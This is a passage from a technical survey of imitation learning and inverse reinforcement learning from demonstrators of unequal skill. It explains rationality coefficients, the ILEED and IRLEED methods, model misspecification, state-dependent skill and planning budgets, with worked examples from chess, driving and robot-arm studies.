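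An imitation learner doesn't know the values, though, and this makes the comparison harder. In a state with two actions it can explain any error rate by choosing a gap to suit, so one person's choices in such states cannot decide between the rules. But data from two people can. Under Boltzmann choice, the logarithm of the odds of picking the better action is $\beta_i \Delta$, so the ratio between two people's log-odds is the same in every state. Under ILEED's rule with fixed weights, what stays the same is the ratio between the amounts by which their success rates exceed 50%. Suppose two Boltzmann choosers have coefficients of 2 and 1:

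| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Better action, $\beta = 2$ | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Better action, $\beta = 1$ | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Ratio of log-odds | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio of excesses over 50% | 1.65 | 1.10 |

No pair of fixed mixture weights can produce both columns, whatever the shared policy is. The test requires data from several people in the same states, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rare in a collection of chess games.

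Beliaev and Pedarsani remark that IRLEED turns into ILEED if every demonstrator knows the true reward and the fit ignores how actions lead to later states. The match is exact for continuous actions when the shared policy is a single normal distribution. Moving $\beta$ away from 1 amounts to raising the policy's probabilities to the power $\beta$ and rescaling them, which changes a normal distribution's variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/\beta$, as in ILEED. For a finite list of actions, the two match only loosely. If the shared policy gives a move zero probability, it stays at zero for any positive $\beta$, whereas ILEED's rule gave Ben, with his weight of 0.4, a 15% chance of playing each such move.

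### From a fixed setting to an estimate

Many IRL methods have the programmer set the coefficient, and Bajgar and colleagues still take it as given. Fixing it is a problem because a surprising action may mean either that the person values something unexpected or that they chose badly. A high fixed coefficient pushes the method towards the first explanation and a low one towards the second.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred the coefficient together with the reward. They criticised Ramachandran and Amir's earlier Bayesian method for linking rewards to behaviour in an ad hoc way. In their description, that method scored a reward by the total value of the actions the person took, without comparing those actions with the ones the person passed over. Boltzmann choice makes this comparison through the sum in its denominator.

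Their basic procedure starts with a prior distribution over rewards and a gamma prior over the coefficient. It draws a candidate for each, computes the policy the pair implies, and calculates the probability of the recorded actions under that policy. It either moves to the new pair or stays with the old one, depending on how well each fits the data. They ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000. The remaining pairs approximate the joint posterior, the distribution over combinations of reward and coefficient given the data.

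In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's tests on randomly generated decision problems and mazes, the policy that was best for the inferred reward consistently outperformed the simulated demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. This is good evidence that a learner can correct for a demonstrator's noise without being told how large it is. It is weaker evidence that the skill estimates are accurate, because the tests measured how well the policies performed, not how close the recovered coefficients were to the true ones. The demonstrators also followed Boltzmann choice exactly, as the method assumed.

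That work had one demonstrator. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave every demonstration its own reward and its own coefficient. The coefficients all come from one gamma distribution with unknown parameters, so each demonstration provides some information about the others. In a test with one 50-step demonstration per task and a different reward in each task, the method had a lower loss than a version that assumed a single reward for everybody. As the number of tasks grew, the method's advantage increased and the single-reward version slowly got worse.

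Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf intended their model to cover several experts who attempt the same task with different preferences. The experts' rewards come from a common distribution, but none is treated as correct, so the model provides no way to measure whether one expert's preferences are further from correct than another's.

They also disliked Boltzmann choice, which they called "rather awkward and hard to justify". They proposed instead a prior on the demonstrator's shortfall, which is how much less the person's policy earns than the best policy, measured from the starting state where the difference is largest. A shortfall of 3 points is easier to interpret than a coefficient of 2, whose meaning depends on the scale of the reward. With longer demonstrations, this version also needed far fewer samples than the one built on Boltzmann choice. The later methods in this section nevertheless kept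 the coefficient.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) also used a joint posterior over reward and coefficient. A learner and a simulated partner shared a cart in a seven-by-seven maze. The partner knew where the rewards were and steered, while the learner decided which doors to unlock. The learner did not know the partner's coefficient, which was 10. Watching the partner in new mazes improved the learner's estimate of the reward much more than watching further trips through the same maze.

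This is probably because a new maze gives the partner new choices, with new gaps in value between actions. Even many recordings of the same few decisions are consistent with many combinations of reward and coefficient. But like the 2011 papers, this paper evaluated the learned reward and not the accuracy of the coefficient, and it estimated the skill of only one partner.

### A precision and a private reward for each person

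IRLEED brings the two ideas together: everybody has their own coefficient, and everybody has their own reward, but the rewards are variations on a shared one. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's basic version the true reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s,a)$. Person $i$ acts on a slightly different reward,

$$r_i(s,a) = (\theta + \varepsilon_i)^\top f(s,a),$$

where the vector $\varepsilon_i$ is that person's error in judging what matters. A delivery driver who overrates motorways has a positive entry in $\varepsilon_i$ for miles of motorway. The person then chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta_i Q_i(s,a))$, where $Q_i$ is the value computed from $r_i$. Beliaev and Pedarsani call $\beta_i$ the person's precision, and describe someone with a small $\varepsilon_i$ as accurate.

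Their $Q_i$ differs a little from the standard one, because it does not assume optimal behaviour from the next step on. With $\gamma$ as the factor that discounts later rewards, it satisfies

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \frac{1}{\beta_i}\log \sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta_i Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

$V_i(s)$ is the average value of the person's choices in state $s$ plus a bonus for variety. The bonus shrinks as precision rises. In a state with two actions, both of value 0, $V_i$ is 0.69 at a precision of 1 and 0.07 at a precision of 10.

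Fitting the model means finding the $\theta$, $\varepsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make the joint likelihood $L$ as large as possible. To see which way each should move, multiply both equations by $\beta_i$. The result describes a person with a precision of 1 whose reward weights are

$$u_i = \beta_i(\theta + \varepsilon_i),$$

so the three quantities affect behaviour only through $u_i$. For a person with a precision of 1, maximum entropy IRL already supplies the derivative. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $u_i$ is

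$$g_i = \tilde f_i - \bar f_i,$$

where $\tilde f_i$ is the person's average feature totals per trajectory and $\bar f_i$ is what the fitted model predicts for that person. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_{\theta} \log L = \sum_i \beta_i\, g_i, \qquad \nabla_{\varepsilon_i} \log L = \beta_i\, g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \beta_i} = (\theta + \varepsilon_i)^\top g_i.$$

These formulas treat everybody as supplying the same number of trajectories. Otherwise that number multiplies each $g_i$.

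Suppose there is one feature, miles of motorway per trip, and its current shared weight is 1. There are two drivers, and neither has a private deviation yet.

| | Precise driver | Erratic driver |
|---|---|---|
| Current $\beta_i$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| Miles observed | 13 | 4 |
| Miles predicted | 11 | 8 |
| Difference $g_i$ | +2 | −4 |
| Contribution to the shared weight, $\beta_i g_i$ | +8 | −2 |

Ordinary IRL would add the differences, get −2, and lower the weight on motorways. IRLEED adds the contributions, gets +6, and raises the weight. Each person's influence on the shared reward is proportional to their precision. This makes sense because someone with a precision of 0 would behave the same way whatever the reward was, so their trips contain no information about it.

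A driver whose precision is so high that they never err shows which of two routes is better but not by how much. Once the model ranks the routes correctly, that driver's $g_i$ is close to zero, so their high weight has little effect. Slightly careless drivers are more useful for learning how much better one route is.

The gradient for $\varepsilon_i$ is the same as in ordinary IRL for one person. Following it adjusts the private deviation until the model predicts that person's feature totals. In the example, the precise driver's deviation moves up and the erratic driver's moves down.

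The gradient for $\beta_i$ compares the reward a person collected with the reward expected under the model, both measured by that person's own perceived reward. The precise driver collected 2 points more than expected, so their precision rises, while the erratic driver's falls because they collected 4 fewer than expected. The same principle produced the coefficients of 17 and 0.58 for the two chess players.

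These updates reinforce one another. A person whose behaviour earns a lot of the current reward is assigned a higher precision, and so has more influence over the next version of the reward. This is what we want if the current reward is roughly right, but if it is wrong, people who share its errors may gain influence.

### Why the private rewards need a penalty

The likelihood depends on $\theta$ and $\varepsilon_i$ only through their sum, so the data are equally likely if we set the shared reward to zero and give each person a private reward that explains their behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn about this solution, which is useless because the goal is to learn the shared reward.

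Zero is only the most extreme case, since we can add any vector to $\theta$ and subtract it from every $\varepsilon_i$ without changing anybody's behaviour. The gradient for $\theta$ is the sum of the gradients for all the $\varepsilon_i$, so once each private deviation has settled, that sum is zero and the shared reward stops changing. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting ones, but they say it isn't the only one, so they cannot guarantee that IRLEED will find it.

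To address this, they penalise the squared size of the deviations, on the assumption that people's rewards vary only slightly from the common one. In the version for complex tasks, neural networks replace the weighted sums, and the penalty applies to the output of each person's deviation network. For two simulated control tasks, they also scaled this output by 0.01 and trained the deviation networks at a tenth of the main network's learning rate.

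We can work out what the penalty does in the weighted-sum version. Suppose we subtract $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2$ from the log-likelihood. At the best fit, the gradient for each deviation gives $\beta_i g_i = \lambda \varepsilon_i$, and the gradient for the shared reward gives $\sum_i \beta_i g_i = 0$. Together these imply

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i = 0.$$

The deviations cancel, so the shared reward is the plain average of the fitted personal rewards. Precision still matters, because the penalty keeps an imprecise person's reward closer to the shared one. But if three equally precise people put weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 on motorways and the penalty is light, the shared weight is about 1.4. If the true weight is 1.0, IRLEED cannot detect that all the errors are in the same direction.

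The independence assumption for judges without an answer key has the same weakness. IRLEED can remove errors particular to individual demonstrators to the extent that they cancel out, but it copies shared errors into the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid-world tests simulated deviations as independent random draws with an average of zero, the kind of error the penalty handles best.

The penalty also requires a fixed reward scale. Otherwise, the fit can cut the penalty to a quarter of its value by halving every reward and doubling every precision, without changing any of the behaviour.

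### When a low coefficient is the model's fault

A rationality coefficient measures how well somebody's behaviour agrees with the values in the model. It therefore depends on the model as well as the person, and a poor model will lower it. Suppose a cyclist always chooses the street without tram tracks, and this is the quicker street half the time. In a model whose only feature is travel time, the cyclist's coefficient is 0, the same as for somebody who tosses a coin at every junction.

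Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this ambiguity in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, where they studied people who push a robot arm to correct it while it carries a cup. A push meant to keep the arm further from the person may also bring it nearer to the table. If the robot's reward has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, an ordinary method will infer that the person wants the cup lower.

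Their test for this is how much effort the person wasted. Let $u$ be the push and $u^{*}$ the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. With $k$ as the number of components in a push, the estimated coefficient is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^{*}\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Suppose an arm has seven joints and receives a push whose squared size is 4. If the least effort needed for the same result is 3.5, the estimate is 7. If it is 0.5, most of the push went into something the known features do not describe, and the estimate is 1.

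Twelve people each corrected the cup's height above the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The robot did not learn during these sessions. Bobu and colleagues later recalculated the coefficients with different sets of features in the robot's model, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another. The estimates were significantly higher for relevant pushes ($F(1,521)=9.91$, $p=0.0017$) and close to zero for irrelevant ones. Because the recorded pushes were the same in every calculation, this is direct evidence that a gap in the model can produce a low coefficient.

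Estimates for the relevant pushes varied widely because some people corrected the robot more skilfully than others. A low estimate can therefore come from either a clumsy push or a missing feature, so the method converts each estimate into a probability that the push was relevant. The lower that probability, the less the method changes the reward.

In a user study, twelve participants corrected the robot on four tasks, with and without this safeguard. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the safeguard brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the participants had been asked to teach ($p=0.001$). When the robot had the feature, the safeguard made no detectable difference. The safeguard stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but doesn't help it learn what the person wanted.

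Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers computed a joint belief over the feature weights and the coefficient, and held the weight vector to a length of 1 so that coefficients were comparable. They tried four situations:

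| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop, a known feature | The right weights and a high coefficient from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from their own body, an unknown feature | No clear weights and the lowest coefficients |
| The same, from a starting position where some safe paths also avoided the laptop | From those paths, a high coefficient and the wrong goal |
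| Keep the cup close to the table, a known feature | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The third situation shows that a high coefficient does not prove that the model is right. If a feature missing from the model is correlated with a known one, the behaviour looks purposeful and the robot infers the wrong purpose with high confidence.

In the fourth situation, the feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration would lower the cup straight down and then move it just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a natural way to carry coffee. Their demonstrations looked noisy because the formula did not match how they understood the instruction.

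The laptop demonstrations also give a reason to estimate skill person by person. The highlighted single demonstration supported a coefficient of around 100, but all 12 together supported a coefficient of around 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues fitted one coefficient to the whole group. Fitting a separate coefficient for each person could have given those two low values without lowering everyone else's.

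IRLEED's private deviation answers part of this objection. If the reward has a feature for tram tracks, the cyclist can have a high precision and a deviation that makes tracks unattractive. If every cyclist avoids them, the shared reward can make them unattractive instead. IRLEED can also model Carol, the chess player with one consistent mistake, as precise but wrong about one kind of position. If nine other players are correct and just as precise, and the penalty is light, about a tenth of her error enters the shared reward.

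But the deviation can only change the weights on features the model has. If nothing in the recording indicates where the tram tracks are, no value of $\varepsilon_i$ will explain the cyclist, and precision still falls to 0. A neural network can build its own features from the recording, so it can make up for a feature the programmer forgot, but it can't recover information the camera didn't capture.

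The penalty creates a further ambiguity, even when all the features are present. Suppose a person keeps choosing an action that the shared reward rates 1 point below the only alternative. The fit can give this person a precision of 0, so each choice has probability one half and lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 2$, or 0.69. Or it can give them a high precision and a deviation just large enough to reverse the gap, so the only loss is the penalty. If the penalty for that deviation is 5, the best fit is a random person for up to seven such choices and a precise but mistaken one from the eighth on, although the person's behavior has not changed.

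Recording people several times in the same state would help show whether they have a reason for their choice, since someone who chooses at random between two actions makes the same choice eight times in a row less than 1% of the time. Consistent choices would not show whether the reason is a good one, however. If a person had a good reason that everyone else had overlooked, IRLEED would record it as an error in $\varepsilon_i$.

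## Skill that varies from state to state

Giving each person a single skill value works badly when people are good at different things. Suppose Ella always acts correctly at a locked door but picks at random beside lava, and Finn does the reverse. Both face the two situations equally often, and in each situation one of four actions is right. With plenty of data, they and two kinds of learner take the right action this often:

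| | At the door | Beside lava |
|---|---|---|
| Ella | 100% | 25% |
| Finn | 25% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| One mixture weight per person | 100% | 50% |

The last row does better than cloning. Under ILEED's rule with one fixed weight per person, the most likely fit gives either Ella or Finn a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 1/3, although they are equally skilled. The data don't determine which of them gets the 1. The table assumes it is Ella, and if it were Finn, the two percentages would swap. A learner that knew who was good at what could be right every time in both places.

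LEOS-IL does not solve this either, because Pan and colleagues have to assume that the demonstrators' weights differ. Here the weights are equal, since half of each person's data comes from good play.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge a program's behaviour instead of demonstrating the task. A judgement's reliability depends on who gives it and which part of the task it concerns, but the leading algorithms at the time treated all judgements as equally reliable.

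### A vector for the person and a vector for the state

The full version of ILEED lets the mixture weight change with the state. Beliaev and colleagues give each person a list of numbers $\omega_i$, and a neural network turns each state into a list $f(s)$ of the same length. The person's skill in that state is

$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

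The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The function $\sigma$ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, so a total of 0 gives a skill of 0.5, a total of 3 gives 0.95 and a total of −3 gives 0.05. We can think of each entry in $f(s)$ as how much the state calls for some ability, and the matching entry in $\omega_i$ as how much of that ability the person has. The learner has to find these abilities itself, and they may not correspond to anything with a name.

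The length of the lists limits what the model can describe. Beliaev and colleagues used lists of two numbers in their test with three specialists. Two numbers are enough there because we can draw three arrows on a page 120° apart, one for each specialist, and give each specialist's own task the same arrow as the specialist. Each person's total is then positive in their own task and negative in the other two. Lists of two numbers are too short for four specialists, because no choice of arrows gives each of them a skill above 0.5 in their own task and below 0.5 in the other three.

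### A worked example

Beliaev and colleagues work through a case with three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The table gives the percentage of the time each policy takes the first, second and third actions.

| | State A, vector (1, 0) | State B, vector (1, 1) | State C, vector (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 / 80 |
| First demonstrator | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 40 |
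| Second demonstrator | 40 / 30 / 30 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 / 80 |
| Behavioural cloning | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| ILEED | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 / 80 |

The first demonstrator is perfect in A and B, and the second in B and C. Cloning averages the two, so it is worse than the better demonstrator in both A and C. ILEED recovers the good policy in all three states by assigning the demonstrators the vectors (50, −1.79) and (−1.79, 50).

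For the first demonstrator in state C, the total is $0\times 50 + 1\times(-1.79) = -1.79$, which gives a skill of about 1/7. The demonstrator therefore follows the good policy a seventh of the time and picks at random otherwise, so the third action has probability $\tfrac{1}{7}\times 80\% + \tfrac{6}{7}\times 33.3\% = 40\%$, which matches the table.

This solution has a higher likelihood than cloning. The average log-likelihood per decision is −0.807 for ILEED and −0.865 for cloning, so after 100 decisions the data are about 300 times as likely under ILEED as under cloning.

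State B needs both abilities. The first demonstrator's total there is $50-1.79$, which gives a skill of almost exactly 1 because a great strength cancels out a weakness. That is correct in this example, but it would often be wrong in practice. Carrying a key along a ledge above lava takes skill with both keys and lava, and somebody who is hopeless with lava will fall in however good they are with keys. Because the model adds abilities, it can only describe such a state by giving it a vector unrelated to the other two.

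### Learning the vectors for the states

The worked example takes the state vectors as given. In practice the learner has to find them too, and the demonstrated actions may not be enough, because most states appear only a few times. Beliaev and colleagues therefore add a second training goal, adapted from a reinforcement learning method called DeepMDP. A small network $g$ looks at the vector for the current state and the action taken, and predicts the vector for the next state. The extra loss is the average distance $D$ between prediction and result:

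$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[D\big(g(f(s),a),\ f(s')\big)\Big].$$

This needs no rewards or skill labels, since every recorded trajectory shows which state followed which. Beliaev and colleagues hope it moves the vectors of similar states closer together. If it does, the learner's estimate of Ella's skill in one lava corridor will carry over to the next.

The extra loss isn't enough on its own. If every state had the same vector, the prediction would always be perfect, but the vectors would be useless. Only the likelihood of the demonstrated actions trains the learner to give doors and lava different vectors. Two states can also have similar consequences but require different abilities, in which case the extra loss would wrongly push their vectors closer together.

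### Three specialists in a grid world

Beliaev and colleagues tested the full model on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles. In Empty, the player walks to a green square. In Lava, the player must pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava, and touching the lava ends the attempt. In Unlock, the player picks up a key and opens a door. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert in one task. In the other two tasks, each followed a good policy only some of the time and otherwise acted at random. The learner received 10,000 state–action pairs from the three demonstrators.

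The table gives the average return over the three tasks, where the maximum is about 1. The columns differ in how often the demonstrators acted well when outside their speciality. The table includes two simplified versions of ILEED, one with a single skill value per person and one that ignores who gave each demonstration.

| | Acted well 1% of the time | 20% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
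| Full ILEED | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ILEED, no state vectors | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| ILEED, no identities | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Cloning | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best demonstrator | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

With the noisiest data, full ILEED beat the best demonstrator by a wide margin, and neither cut-down version came close. The version without identities can learn only which states are harder for everybody. Each task had one expert and two near-random players, so no task was harder for the group as a whole, and this version did no better than cloning. The version without state vectors is in the same position as the learner that has to choose between Ella and Finn.

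The learner could have earned its return of 0.70 without mastering all three tasks. The pre-trained policies behind the demonstrations earned 0.97 in Empty and 0.95 in Lava, so a policy that matched them there and always failed in Unlock would average 0.64. Beliaev and colleagues confirm that most of the failures were in Unlock.

ILEED's advantage over the best demonstrator disappears as the demonstrators get better outside their specialities. When they acted well half the time outside their speciality, ILEED earned 0.86 and the best demonstrator 0.90. On clean data, ILEED earned 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94. Cloning fell short by about as much on clean data, so most of that gap probably comes from copying behaviour with a small network and not from estimating skill.

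This test suits the model well because skill changes only from one task to the next, so the state vector needs to encode little more than the current task. The demonstrators' errors are also random, as the model assumes.

In their other three experiments, Beliaev and colleagues found that letting skill vary by state did not improve performance. This is unsurprising for the simulated players, whose skill was constant by design. The other two experiments used recordings of people controlling a robot arm and playing chess endgames, where skill surely varies. But the chess data came in five rating bands, and the strengths of individual players would largely average out within a band. The robot task was a single short manipulation, which leaves less room for specialists.

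They also had not compared the state-dependent estimates with the true skills, even in simulation, and list this as a limitation. The return of 0.70 shows that the estimates were good enough to learn from, but a fitted model can have the right policy in a state and still have inaccurate estimates of how bad the weaker demonstrators are there.

Later methods let skill vary less from state to state. Beliaev and Pedarsani went back to one precision per person in IRLEED, although its private deviations still let a person misjudge particular features. Pan and colleagues also kept one number per person, but added a score for each state–action pair. That score is the same whoever supplied the pair, so it cannot show that Ella is the one to copy at doors. Pan and colleagues argue that ILEED had low returns in their tests because it depends heavily on good state vectors and gives biased skill estimates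 when data are sparse. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### Rationality that depends on the state or the feature

The rationality coefficient can vary by state too. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes it a weighted sum of the state's features $\phi(s)$, with a separate weight vector $w_i$ for each person and a cost that everybody shares:

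$$P_i(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s\in\xi} \beta_i(s)\,c(s)\Big), \qquad \beta_i(s) = w_i^\top\phi(s), \qquad c(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s).$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $c(s)$ is the true cost of passing through state $s$. The skill weights and cost weights enter the formula in the same way, so with only one person, swapping them doesn't change the likelihood of the data. Lerner points out that we need data from several people with a common goal to tell the two apart.

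A more serious problem is that the coefficient multiplies the cost of each state, so the model treats people who are less skilled in a state as if they cared less about its cost. Suppose one route crosses two squares of lava that cost 10 each, for a total of 20, and a safe route crosses eight ordinary squares that cost 1 each, for a total of 8. For a person with a coefficient of 1 on ordinary floor and 0.1 on lava, the lava route counts as only $2\times 0.1\times 10 = 2$, while the safe route still counts as 8. The model therefore predicts that this person will choose the lava route 99.8% of the time, although a clumsy person would surely keep away from lava. We could avoid this by assuming that people plan with the true costs and applying the coefficient only to the choice between actions in each state, as ordinary Boltzmann choice does.

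Lerner planned experiments on recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game but did not run them. The only result is a small grid-world test in which the method recovered the parameters of simulated behaviour.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, attach the coefficient to features of the reward instead. Somebody teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop on the table. In their model, a trajectory $\tau$ with feature totals $\phi_k(\tau)$ has probability

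$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\theta_k\,\phi_k(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\theta_k$ is how much the person values feature $k$ and $\beta_k$ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product matters. If the demonstrations imply a product of 0.2 for distance from the laptop, the person may care a little and have paid full attention ($0.2\times 1$), or care a lot and have paid hardly any ($2\times 0.1$).

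Merker and colleagues settle this with a second set of demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between the first demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more examples. The two sets share one reward but have different coefficients, like two demonstrators of different skill who want the same thing. If the product rises to 2 in the second set, the person cared about the feature all along, and if it stays near zero, they were indifferent.

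In a study with a real robot arm, twelve people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested how much the request helped, not whether the robot could identify the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues set each person's coefficients to high or low values tuned on simulated data, rather than estimating them.

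### A limited budget for planning

Skill can also vary between states because some decisions take more thought than others. Suppose a chess player looks three moves ahead. In one position a tempting capture loses a rook two moves later, and in another it loses a rook five moves later. The player avoids the first trap every time and falls into the second. Boltzmann choice based on the true values can't explain this, because the capture lowers the true value by the same amount in both positions.

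Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the thinking itself. A person runs a planning procedure, stops after $b$ steps and acts on what they have found so far. The budget $b$ can differ from one decision to the next, so each person or group has a distribution $p_i(b)$ over budgets:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\ \pi(a\mid s;\ b).$$

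A small search budget causes errors only in states where finding the answer requires a deeper search than the budget allows. The planning procedure determines which states are hard, so nobody has to supply a vector for each state.

Summing over all budgets takes little extra computation if the procedure works in stages and can give an answer at any stage. A search to depth 20, for example, passes through every smaller depth, so a single run provides all the terms.

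Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on mazes with five exits of different value. They simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. When a Boltzmann model was fitted to the same data, the agents' rationality coefficients did not differ significantly. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. But the agents planned exactly as the budget model assumes, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

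The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". A more thoughtful one notices that another patch is also purple and calls the target "blue". The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning about the other player. Jacob and colleagues used data from 948 games and divided pairs of players into six groups by how often they won. In the fitted model, the weakest group was purely literal and the stronger groups were a mixture of literal and thoughtful speakers. Modelling the budgets hardly improved prediction. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the target 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With game rounds grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

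For chess, the planning procedure was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play one position at a time, and the budget was the number of positions explored. Jacob and colleagues trained a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, using about 6 million moves played online. They then held the network's position values fixed and fitted budgets to about 74,000 moves by players in three rating bands (800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200).

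| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 42.06% |
| Same search for everybody | 43.64% |
| Fitted reliance on the network's first suggestion, by rating band | 43.77% |
| Fitted planning budget, by rating band | 44.17% |

The gain over the next-best model is about 48 moves in a test set of 12,040.

The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating. Jacob and colleagues report this as a trend, without a correlation coefficient. With only three bands, the order would be correct by chance one time in six, although the same pattern in the other groupings makes chance a less likely explanation. They fitted budgets to whole bands, so the result does not show that the method could rank two individual players.

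Budgets also rose with the opponent's rating, though this may partly reflect the player's own rating, since chess sites usually pair people of similar strength. They rose with the time available too, so a budget isn't a fixed trait. The same person will seem more skilled in a slow game than in a fast one, so budgets from different time limits are not comparable.

A planning budget does not describe specialists such as Ella and Finn, whose strengths depend on the subject rather than how far ahead they have to look. It also requires a way to simulate what each action leads to, which ILEED does not need. Its accuracy depends on how good the guess about how people plan is.

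### Hard states and unskilled people

A person who makes many mistakes may be unskilled or may have faced hard decisions. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or a draw. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments. Features of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left. Some of these features were simple, such as the number of legal moves and how many of them were blunders.

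A raw error rate therefore says a lot about which positions a player reached. To separate the two influences, we need people whose states overlap. Suppose that Gita acts correctly 80% of the time in one state and Hugo 50% of the time in another, and neither visits the other's state. Gita may be better, or her state may be easier. Now a third person, Ivo, visits both:

- If Ivo also gets 80% in Gita's state and 50% in Hugo's, the states differ in difficulty, and Gita and Hugo are equally able.
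- If Ivo gets 65% in both, the states are equally hard and Gita is better.

Educational testing has an exact version of this argument. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, $a_i - d_j$. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where people answer different questions. We can draw a dot for each person and each question, and a line between each person and every question they answered. The data determine every ability and difficulty, up to one common shift, exactly when the lines join all the dots into one network. If the dots form two separate clusters, we can raise all the abilities and difficulties in one cluster by the same amount without changing the predictions for any question a person answered.

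People can be compared even when they are connected only indirectly. Chen and colleagues used the model to compare students who took different test forms with some questions in common, and US senators who never served at the same time. In one simulation, 5,000 people were split into five groups, and each group answered a different set of 100 questions from a pool of 200. Estimates of ability were typically off by about 0.25 on a scale from −2 to 2.

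One link is enough in principle, but it may be weak. If Ivo makes only 20 decisions in each state, with success rates of 80% and 50%, his data alone contribute a standard error of about 0.7 to the estimated difference in ability between Gita and Hugo. The apparent difference is only 1.4, and more data from Gita or Hugo will not reduce that error.

An imitation learner needs more overlap than the Rasch model does because it has no answer key and must work out the right action from the same data. If everybody acts at random in some state, the learner can't tell whether the state is too hard for them or all the actions are equally good. ILEED's vectors also have more numbers to determine. If each state's vector has two entries, the learner needs demonstrations in that state from at least two people with different strengths before it can work out the vector, even if it already knows the good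 policy and both people's vectors.

Exact overlap is rare in games such as chess, so ILEED relies on similarity and treats two lava corridors as the same place if the network gives them similar vectors. This lets it compare people who never visited the same state, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the network identifies similar states. The network will do this worst where data are scarce, and people tend to produce little data in states they avoid because they lack skill there.

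## Fitting skill and policy together

A learner can use the joint likelihood to estimate skill and find a good policy together, even though each task seems to require the other to be done first. Any candidate policy, combined with any candidate set of skills, gives the recorded actions some probability, so the learner can start from a rough guess at both and keep changes that make those actions more probable.

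### How much each action counts

Under ILEED's rule for a finite list of actions, a person with mixture weight $\rho$ produces an action from the shared policy with probability $\rho\,\pi(a\mid s)$ and by random choice with probability $(1-\rho)/|A|$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recorded action came from the policy is

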